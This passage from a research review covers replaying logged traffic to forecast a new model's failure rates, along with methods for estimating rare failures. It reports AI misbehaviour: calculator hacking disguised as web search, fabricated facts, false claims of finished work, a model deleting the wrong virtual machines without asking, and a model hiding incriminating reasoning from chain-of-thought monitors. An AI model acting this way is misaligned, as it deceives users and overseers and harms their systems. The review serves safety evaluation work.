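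Williams and colleagues explain the result partly by the fact that GPT-5.4 failed about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This split favours replay in the first group and the previous-rate baseline in the second, because the baseline's error is the size of the change and so must be at least 1.5 in the first group and less than 1.5 in the second. Still, if a new model is likely to behave very differently, the old rates are a poor guide and replay may be a better one. For a minor update, replay may not improve on the old rates.

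### Forecasts revised after release

The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, recording their forecasts and tests in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They submitted the first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, but kept the same categories, measurement period and statistical tests. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

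After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors, both of which had made replay look better. One was in the code that calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. The other was a copying mistake in the previous-rate baseline, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table gives the results at each stage. A negative average difference favours replay.

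| Forecasts | Baseline | Categories in which replay had the better score | Average difference in score (millionths) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Previous rate | 11 of 20 | +48 | 0.64 |
| March 6, before release | Challenging Prompts | 7 of 9 | −58 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | Previous rate | 12 of 20 | −78 | 0.20 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | Challenging Prompts | 8 of 9 | −92 | 0.006 |
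| After corrections | Previous rate | 11 of 20 | +32 | 0.66 |
| After corrections | Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | −61 | 0.047 |

The comparison with previous rates changed between April and the final version only because the one miscopied number was corrected. The correction moved the average difference by 111 millionths, which turned a small advantage for replay into a small disadvantage.

Against Challenging Prompts, the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. Nine categories allow only 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them were at least as favourable to replay as the real result. Two more such combinations would have put the p-value above 0.05. Nearly all of replay's advantage came from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers in the test, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns. Replay predicted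 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

Williams and colleagues changed the analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they no longer describe the result as confirmatory, even though the p-value is still below 0.05. The headline figures are the same in the June and July 2026 versions of the paper.

The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three stages, especially because both corrections weakened their case. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which didn't clearly beat either baseline. The April forecasts are better evidence of what the improved method can do, but the method needs a second test on a model released after the forecasts are made.

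### The discovery of calculator hacking

Replay can also find failures that the old logs don't contain. Calculator hacking, or passing off arithmetic in the browser tool as a web search, first appeared with GPT-5.1, so grading more of GPT-5's responses would not have found it. But GPT-5's users had already sent the kind of message that triggers it, so the behaviour could appear when GPT-5.1 answered those messages in a replay. Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated deployment would have found it before release. Replay has an advantage over a fixed set of tests here because no one had to think of the failure first and write a test for it.

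However, this was a retrospective check on a behaviour that the researchers already knew about and that was very common. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. Fabricated facts reached 322.3 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4, so the rate of calculator hacking was presumably higher. If a replay of 200,000 turns reproduced that rate, it would contain more than 600 examples. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 turns would appear about twice, and the audit's success with 600 examples gives little reason to expect that the audit would detect two.

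One success is also weak evidence of how many kinds of new failure the audit would catch. An audit that catches 5% of them has a 5% chance of passing a single test, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only catch rates below 5%. To show that the audit catches at least 90% of new failures, the researchers would need 29 successes in a row. Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited.

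The researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. This is reassuring about common failures but doesn't show that rare ones are absent, because they could have gone unnoticed both in the audit and outside it. A better check would be to plant invented failures in a replay, some hundreds of times and others only two or three times, then run the audit without specifying what to look for and count how many it finds.

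### Replay in later system cards

OpenAI began publishing replay estimates in its system cards before it finished the study. For GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 traffic through the new model and warned that changes in traffic and in its own processing made the estimates imperfect. It never fairly checked those forecasts against later production rates. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the replay system had changed too much in the meantime for the two to be comparable. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only model for which OpenAI had published a check of forecasts made without knowing the outcomes.

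For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's ChatGPT traffic through Sol, the largest of the three models in the release. It compared the result with a replay of GPT-5.5 rather than GPT-5.5's production rates. If the replay environment halves the rate of some failure for both models, the predicted relative change will still be correct. The comparison doesn't correct for errors that affect only one model.

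The replay predicted about the same amount of prohibited content as with GPT-5.5. OpenAI found two significant changes in this group:

- Prohibited sexual content rose by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of turns.
- Unsafe responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from about 0.03% to 0.02%.

Among the misalignment categories, concealed uncertainty fell by 10% and false claims of completed work fell by about 30%. OpenAI judged that the rise in sexual content didn't materially change the model's risk. OpenAI used a significance level of 10% and didn't correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, up to two would look significant by chance on average, so one or two of these changes may not be real.

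OpenAI also measured how well a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic reproduced the production rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misalignment. To judge whether such errors are larger than chance would produce, OpenAI plotted the range that would contain 90% of them if the replay were perfect. The upper limit is approximately

$$\exp\left(1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{K_1} + \frac{1}{K_2}}\right)$$

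where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of failures in the two samples. With 100 failures in each, the limit is 1.26. With four in each, it is about 3.2, so even a perfect replay can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three when a failure is rare. Most of the errors for prohibited content were within the range, but several for misalignment were outside it.

The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, and the audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The first result is less convincing because replay had badly underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. OpenAI has improved the replay system since then, but it hadn't yet published a comparison with Sol's production traffic.

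OpenAI also replayed coding tasks from its own employees, where a failure can do more damage than in a chat. It took prefixes from sessions with GPT-5.5 and an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and had both GPT-5.5 and the final Sol continue each one. A monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has seen level 4 only in artificial tests of the monitor.

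Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the replay, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. In one real incident, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. This is the most relevant success so far for severe failures, because replay correctly predicted that they would become more common. But it is one comparison within one company, and some of the replayed traffic came from an early version of Sol. OpenAI describes the overall rates as low and warns that its employees use the model differently from outside customers.

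OpenAI ran a simulation for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misalignment as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that drop could come from the monitor missing more failures. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI had judged Sol's misalignment in coding tasks by reading the chain of thought, and if it did the same for Astra, the monitor may have missed a larger share of the failures. However, most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which it was told to do so. OpenAI's other alignment tests also found that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol. A real improvement therefore seems likely, though its size is less certain.

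On September 9, six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Sample size is one reason for caution about the simulation, because by the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000.

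## How closely does a replay match real use?

A replay can go wrong because the candidate model runs in a test system instead of the live product, or because it continues conversations that users had with an older model. Williams and colleagues measured the two sources of error separately for GPT-5.4 and found that the test system caused the worst errors.

### Environment error and prefix error

For each failure, the researchers compared three rates. The real rate, $r(5.4)$, comes from GPT-5.4's production traffic. The forecast, $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$, comes from GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic, which gives $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then the product of two other ratios:

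$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment error}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{prefix error}}$$

Environment error is the difference between a model's results in the replay and in production on the same traffic. Apart from chance, any difference must come from the replay system, for example from a browser tool that works differently. Prefix error is the difference that results from changing only whose conversations the model continues, while the model and the replay system stay the same.

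The two errors can cancel. Suppose a failure's real rate in GPT-5.4 is 20 per 100,000 turns, but a fault in the replay's tools hides half of the cases, so a replay of GPT-5.4's own traffic shows only 10. If GPT-5.2's users sent twice as many of the messages that trigger the failure, a forecast from their traffic comes out at 20, which matches the real rate. Repairing the tools would then raise the forecast to 40, double the real rate. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that a replay is realistic, and a developer needs to check the environment separately.

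In the GPT-5.4 study, environment error was the largest source of error in the categories with the biggest misses. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The largest error was for calculator hacking. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the replay predicted a sharp fall when the rate actually tripled. Old conversations can explain only a small part of this error. If prefix error was at most a factor of 2.5, the replay environment must have reduced the rate at least eightfold, even when GPT-5.4 answered its own users' messages. The researchers suspect that most of their environment error came from generating replay responses with different software from the production system. They have since corrected this difference.

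OpenAI describes the result as good news because it expects the replay system to be easier to improve than the match between old and new conversations. A developer can also measure environment error before a release by replaying the old model on its own traffic, as OpenAI later did with GPT-5.5. Calculator hacking occurred at a rate of 11.0 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2, so a sample of 200,000 turns should contain 22 cases. If the replay had also suppressed the behaviour eightfold in GPT-5.2, it would have shown about three cases, a clear warning of environment error.

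The same check can be used to correct a forecast, though not reliably. In replay, GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 harassment failures per 100,000 turns, compared with 56.0 in production. Multiplying GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 by 56.0/37.6 raises it to 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But across the nine prohibited-content categories for which Williams and colleagues publish these figures, the correction improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged. The geometric mean of the errors falls only from about 1.5 to 1.4.

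### Why old conversations can mislead

A prefix contains the old model's answers, except at the start of a conversation. If GPT-5.4 replays the third turn of the loan conversation, its input includes two of GPT-5.2's answers above the question about monthly payments. It may copy their format or repeat their mistakes, and it may behave differently than it would after two answers of its own.

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with nine models from several companies. One model wrote every answer except the last, and a second model wrote the last. The researchers compared the second model's score with its score when it wrote every answer itself. The users' messages came from fixed benchmarks, so only the earlier answers differed. On Multi-IF, which adds formatting instructions over three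 turns, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 18 showed a significant change at the 5% level, while about four would be expected by chance.

Switching models mid-conversation sometimes changed scores even within the same family. On CoQA, a set of questions about a passage, switching between GPT-5 variants made almost no difference. But on Multi-IF, the small GPT-5 nano scored about ten points higher when GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 had written the earlier answers. The pair most like a release replay is Gemini 3 Flash finishing conversations that its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had begun. Its score fell by 1.5 points on CoQA and rose by 1 point on Multi-IF, and neither change was significant at the 5% level. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers used only 200 conversations per benchmark, so a failure that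 occurs in 10 of 100,000 turns could become several times more common without visibly affecting these scores.

Agents, which work through long tasks with tools, may be affected more because their prefixes contain much more of the old model's work. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model start a series of related tasks, such as shopping within a budget, and another finish it. They measured how far the second model's habits moved towards those of the first:

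$$\pi_{X \to Y} = \frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}$$

In this formula, $v_X$ and $v_Y$ measure a habit, such as how often a model checks its work, when models $X$ and $Y$ each work alone. The term $v_{X \to Y}$ measures the same habit in $Y$ after it inherits $X$'s history. (The arrow runs from the old model to the new one, the reverse of OpenAI's notation.) The result is 0 if $Y$ kept its own habit and 1 if it fully adopted $X$'s.

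Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, normally checks its work and mentions the budget more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's shopping history, it did both nearly as rarely as the smaller model. It also performed worse, while the smaller model generally performed better after inheriting the larger one's history. The quality of the inherited purchases could explain part of this, but the pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same successes and failures.

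If failures carry over in the same way, replay will underestimate how much a new model differs from the old one. Suppose the old model fails in 10 of 100,000 turns and the new one, after its own earlier turns, in 40. With a $\pi$ of 0.5, the replay would show 25 failures, which is only half the actual rise. OpenAI's chat results don't suggest an effect this strong in every category, since replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would more than triple. Choi and colleagues found less transfer when they removed the old model's reasoning from the history, so a replay should be less affected if its prefixes contain only what the user saw.

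A developer can test for this before a release by keeping the users' messages and changing the earlier answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced every earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, the gain was almost the same when they repeated the word to match the length of the original answers, so the content of those answers mattered, not just their length.

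In another test, Li and colleagues replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score, but most individual replacements made no difference. The 64% figure probably overstates the effect on ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose conversations with room to improve and tried several replacements in each. For a release replay, it would be more useful to have the candidate model rewrite all the earlier answers. If its failure rate in the last turn then changed, the old model's text would be distorting the forecast.

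Rewriting the answers doesn't show how users would have reacted to them. The loan customer may have asked for the monthly payment only because GPT-5.2 explained interest rates without calculating anything. If GPT-5.4 had given the figure in its first answer, the customer might have left satisfied or asked about early repayment instead. Li and colleagues say their estimates exclude such changes in user behavior. Logs of long conversations also overrepresent users who were willing to keep talking to the old model.

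A developer could include users' reactions to the new model by simulating several turns, with another model playing the user. Williams and colleagues report a preliminary finding that extra turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. This supports using the single-turn method, which takes less compute, for the failures they track, most of which can occur in one response. The finding doesn't rule out that real users adapt, because a simulated user may react less than a real one. It is also weak evidence about failures that build up over many turns, such as a model gradually reinforcing a user's delusion. OpenAI says simulating several turns may still become important for making replays more realistic.

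New features cause a different problem, because the old logs contain few requests that the old model couldn't handle. If a new model can book flights, people will ask it to, and a replay of last month's conversations won't include those requests. A larger sample from the same month doesn't help. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that replay would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released about three months apart, so a prefix error of at most 2.5 may be close to the best case.

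### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Replays matched production less closely when the prefixes came from WildChat, a public set of much older conversations. In 2023 and 2024, volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The average error against production rates was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private data.

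This is a surprisingly small loss for prefixes two or three years out of date. But both averages include environment error, which could hide some of the effect of the old conversations or cancel it. WildChat was also less useful for comparing models. Estimates based on it were right 63.9% of the time about which of two GPT-5 models had the lower failure rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Replaying old conversations can reveal a new model's failures. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 as in production, so people were already making the kind of request that triggers it.

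The results were much worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents:

- claiming to have completed work
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

They report that raw errors in these six categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. That number is hard to interpret. The same post gives an average error of 3.6 for misalignment as a whole, and these six make up most of the misalignment categories, so the two figures can't be averages on the same scale. The 37-fold figure probably comes from a few extreme ratios, such as a category with almost no cases on WildChat. But the six categories also did significantly worse on a likelihood score that allows for small counts, so the difference seems real.

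WildChat is a poor match for agent work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Outside researchers can use it to study ordinary chat failures, but not to learn how often a coding agent deletes the wrong files.

Replaying public chats, such as those in WildChat, may be more useful for comparing companies, because no company can replay another's private logs. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios involving risks such as deception and sabotage. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

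Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri rankings. WildChat may measure something general that also predicts severe misbehaviour, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common failures, such as giving in to bad requests. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is little evidence about rare, severe failures, because neither ranking would be measuring them.

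### Simulating tools that depend on the outside world

A replay can store a conversation exactly, but the outside data and systems it relied on change. For example, a web search for mortgage rates returns different results a month later. The problem is much larger for a coding agent, since one session can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services.

Recreating the original environment exactly is often impossible. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems instead is unacceptable, because the test could cause the harm it is meant to predict. If the model tends to delete the wrong virtual machines, a replay with real access would delete them.

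Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate model issues a command, the simulator writes the result that the command would have returned. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The original session, so that a command the old model also ran can return the same result. This also reproduces temporary faults, such as a lost connection.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, including files that the programmer hadn't yet saved to the project's version history. The simulator can run commands on this copy in an isolated container.
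- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to online services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would have returned without changing anything.

The researchers tested this on the Codex sessions from OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up. The researchers also used agents to improve the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds, which makes the test harder than one with a fixed judge.

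### Why a realistic simulation can still miss rare failures

The judge's score depends on what usually happens in a session. Suppose a failure occurs in 1% of real sessions and never in simulated ones, and a perfect judge has no other clue. It would have to guess in the 99% of pairs without the failure, so it would pick the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, which matches the published figure. A score of 49.5% therefore can't rule out that the simulation completely misses a failure that happens once in 100 sessions, let alone one that happens once in 100,000.

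The judge's score is a poor guide to failure rates, because sessions can look equally realistic while containing different numbers of failures. In the study, GPT-5.4 produced the real sessions and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most categories in this pre-deployment test, yet the judge couldn't tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.

Comparing failure rates is a more direct test. OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 repeat its own coding sessions with simulated tools, and reports that the misalignment rates were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. This is better evidence than the judge's score, at least for the more common categories. For a rare failure, the error bars are so wide that the simulated rate can easily fall within them and still be wrong by a large factor.

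The simulation may also be least realistic where severe failures occur. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool faults often provoke misalignment, but a language model asked for a plausible tool result will probably produce a normal one more often than a strange one. The record of the original session can supply real faults, but it helps less when the new model departs from that record, as it does whenever it does something the old model never did.

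For example, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted work on the wrong virtual machines. To reproduce that failure, the simulator would have to report that the machines the user named were missing and list others that the model could mistake for them. If it invented the missing machines, the failure wouldn't happen. Read-only access to the live service could supply the correct list, but the service would still list a machine after the model deleted it in the simulation, so the simulator would have to keep track of deletions.

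A developer could test how realistic a replay is by collecting real incidents and replaying each one many times from just before the failure, using the model that caused it. If the model never repeats a failure in hundreds of attempts, the simulation may be missing something that triggered it. This would test the simulation on the events that matter most, though it wouldn't give a failure rate.

### Whether the model recognises a replay

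A replay would also be misleading if the candidate model recognised it as a test and behaved better than usual. Williams and colleagues therefore included replays when they asked GPT-5.2 to tell real conversations from tests. They also used monitors to check the model's chain of thought for statements that it was being tested for alignment and for any reasoning about how others were overseeing it.

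| Measure | Production | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The classifier seemed to identify the traditional tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

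The replays were much closer to production than to the tests on all three measures. The remaining differences between replay and production are probably too large to be chance, since each figure for the two is based on at least 224,000 conversations. But signs of awareness were rarer in replay than in production, so there is no indication that the model could tell it was in a replay.

In this experiment, however, GPT-5.2 replayed conversations that contained its own earlier answers. In a release replay, another model wrote those answers. The GPT-5.4 forecasts provide a small check on the effect of this difference, because one of the 20 categories counts turns in which the model's reasoning includes a claim that it is in an evaluation. The rate was 2.7 per 100,000 turns when GPT-5.4 replayed GPT-5.2's conversations and 2.2 per 100,000 in production, so the other model's answers didn't make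 GPT-5.4 mention evaluations much more often.

These figures can't rule out that a model recognises replays rarely, or without writing it down. If it recognised one replay in a million, the percentages in the table would not visibly change. But if those were exactly the conversations where it would otherwise have done something severe, the replay would miss the failures entirely.

### Whether models notice another model's answers

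*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tests whether models can tell that someone has inserted or changed their earlier answers. It mentions the replay of production conversations as one of the methods this ability could affect.

The experiment closest to a chat replay replaced some of the assistant's answers in existing conversations with text from other sources. When asked about the answers, several of the 14 models tested did well above chance at telling replaced answers from original ones. With the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, a replaced answer scored as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when simply asked to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so unprompted.

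A release replay should be harder to recognise because the same old model wrote all the earlier answers, so no single one stands out. But the candidate can compare the style of those answers with its own. How well this works depends heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.5 could tell its own coding sessions from those of other models but was close to guessing on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

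Some of the apparent skill came from flaws in the test software. When one program reloaded saved conversations, it added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answers, and removing them substantially changed how often models claimed the messages as their own. A developer should therefore inspect the raw text that the candidate receives in a replay, because a formatting difference invisible to users can reveal that the conversation isn't live.

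A model's behaviour can change even if it doesn't recognise that text was inserted. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 an earlier answer that contradicted its usual preference, such as choosing blockbuster games over indie games, and asked for a final choice. In 28% of trials, it returned to its usual preference but still identified the inserted answer as its own when asked. Choi and colleagues found the opposite effect, with models adopting the habits in the history. Another model's answers can therefore move the candidate towards the old behaviour or away from it, so the direction of prefix error can vary.

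G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a subtler effect in the probabilities that models give to possible next words. They measured the entropy of these probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of word or word fragment $v$. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next and high when many continuations are plausible. Each of five chat models had lower entropy while reading its own answers than while reading another model's answers to the same questions. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

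This could matter for rare failures, because higher entropy gives more probability to unlikely responses. If earlier text from another model makes the candidate less certain, a replay may produce some failures more often than real use would. The effect should weaken as the candidate writes its response, since the most recent text is then its own. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, not failure rates, so the size of any bias is unknown. Developers can check for it by comparing first messages, which have no earlier answers before them, with later ones. If forecasts are accurate for first messages but consistently too high later in conversations, the old model's text is a likely cause.

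## How can failures too rare to appear in a replay be estimated?

A replay usually generates one response to each logged prefix, which shows whether the candidate model failed that time but not how likely it was to fail. A prefix on which the model fails once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look the same as one on which it never fails. Several recent methods estimate such small probabilities without waiting for a failure to occur by chance. Most of them work on one prompt at a time. In a replay, the prompt is the logged prefix, which is everything the model receives before it answers.

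### Rare prompts and rare responses

Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the model's response to prompt $x$ fails. The deployment rate is the average of this chance over all $N$ prompts:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i)$$

A failure rate of 1 in 10 million can arise in very different ways. The table's last column gives the number of random prompts a developer would need to estimate the rate with a 10% relative standard error, if each prompt's failure probability were known exactly. If the developer instead sampled only one response per prompt, the number would be about 1 billion in all three cases.

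| How the failures arise | Calculation | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails once in 10 million attempts | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 |
| 1 prompt in 1,000 fails once in 10,000 attempts, and the rest never fail | $10^{-3} \times 10^{-4}$ | about 100,000 |
| 1 prompt in 10 million always fails, and the rest never fail | $10^{-7} \times 1$ | about 1 billion |

The variance of the estimate explains the difference. If the developer picks $n$ random prompts and generates $k$ responses to each, it is

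$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(p(X))}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(X)(1-p(X))\,]}{nk}$$

Extra responses to the same prompts reduce only the second term. When every prompt is equally risky, the first term is zero, so a developer can study a single prompt with a method for rare responses. When a few prompts always fail, the second term is zero, so extra responses are useless and the developer has to find those prompts, for example by sampling more heavily where a classifier predicts failure. Cases in between require good estimates of small probabilities on many prompts.

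There is good evidence that many prompts have a small chance of causing a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them. The corresponding figures were 1.6% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.3% and 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

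A prompt's wording also matters a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, again without trickery. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. A developer who precisely measures the failure rate for one wording may therefore know little about the rate across everything users type.

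### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use failure probabilities on a small sample of prompts to forecast what will happen on a much larger number. They first estimate $p(x)$ for each sampled prompt, either by generating many responses or by calculating the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer. They then convert each probability into a score,

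$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\ln P(\psi > s) \approx a s + b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the share of prompts with a score above $s$, and $a$ is negative because fewer prompts have higher scores. The line is an assumption from extreme value theory, in which the highest values from many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, whose tail gives a straight line on this scale.

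To forecast the riskiest prompt in $n$, they set the share to $1/n$ and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The published version of the first formula has $-b$ instead of $+b$, which doesn't follow from the line before it.)

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds that the riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of failing per attempt, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a one-in-10,000 chance. If this trend continues, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5, where $p$ is the riskiest prompt's probability of failure. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then fail about once in 460 attempts, the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60, and the riskiest in a million about once in 15. The developer would probably see no failures after generating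 one response to each of the 1,000 tested prompts.

The same curve gives the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It also gives the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ prompts gets one response:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - p(x_i)\big)$$

In the main test, a model wrote prompts meant to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts per substance to make forecasts for 10,000 or more. They compared their method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the sampled prompts. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

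| Forecast | Fit to the ten riskiest prompts | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, where even a huge ratio has little practical effect. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, which makes its bias the better one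 for safety purposes.

Those results use the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers generated 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. The average error for the riskiest prompt fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They included only substances for which the riskiest of 100 prompts failed less than half the time. But 500 responses are too few to measure a probability far below 1 in 500, so the test doesn't show whether the method works as well for much rarer failures.

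Jones and colleagues also tested prompts without hostile intent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown, each time following one of 100,000 system prompts for roles in fields such as sales and medicine. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that would make it choose the bad option were off by an average of 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal curve. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

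Anyone who can query a model repeatedly can use the version based on many responses. The version based on a fixed answer also needs the model's word probabilities. Both assume that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A random sample of recent logs is a natural choice, but the forecast will fail if a new feature brings in different requests or attackers change their approach. In the experiments, the forecast volume was at most a thousand times the sample size. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line twice as far as that on a logarithmic scale.

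The method also can't detect a failure that no sampled prompt comes close to triggering. If one prompt in 10 million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, the probabilities on ordinary prompts carry no information about it. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest failure probability during deployment, which would let a developer refit the line as traffic changes. That helps with gradual change but would give no warning of the hidden phrase.

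### Generating responses with an altered model

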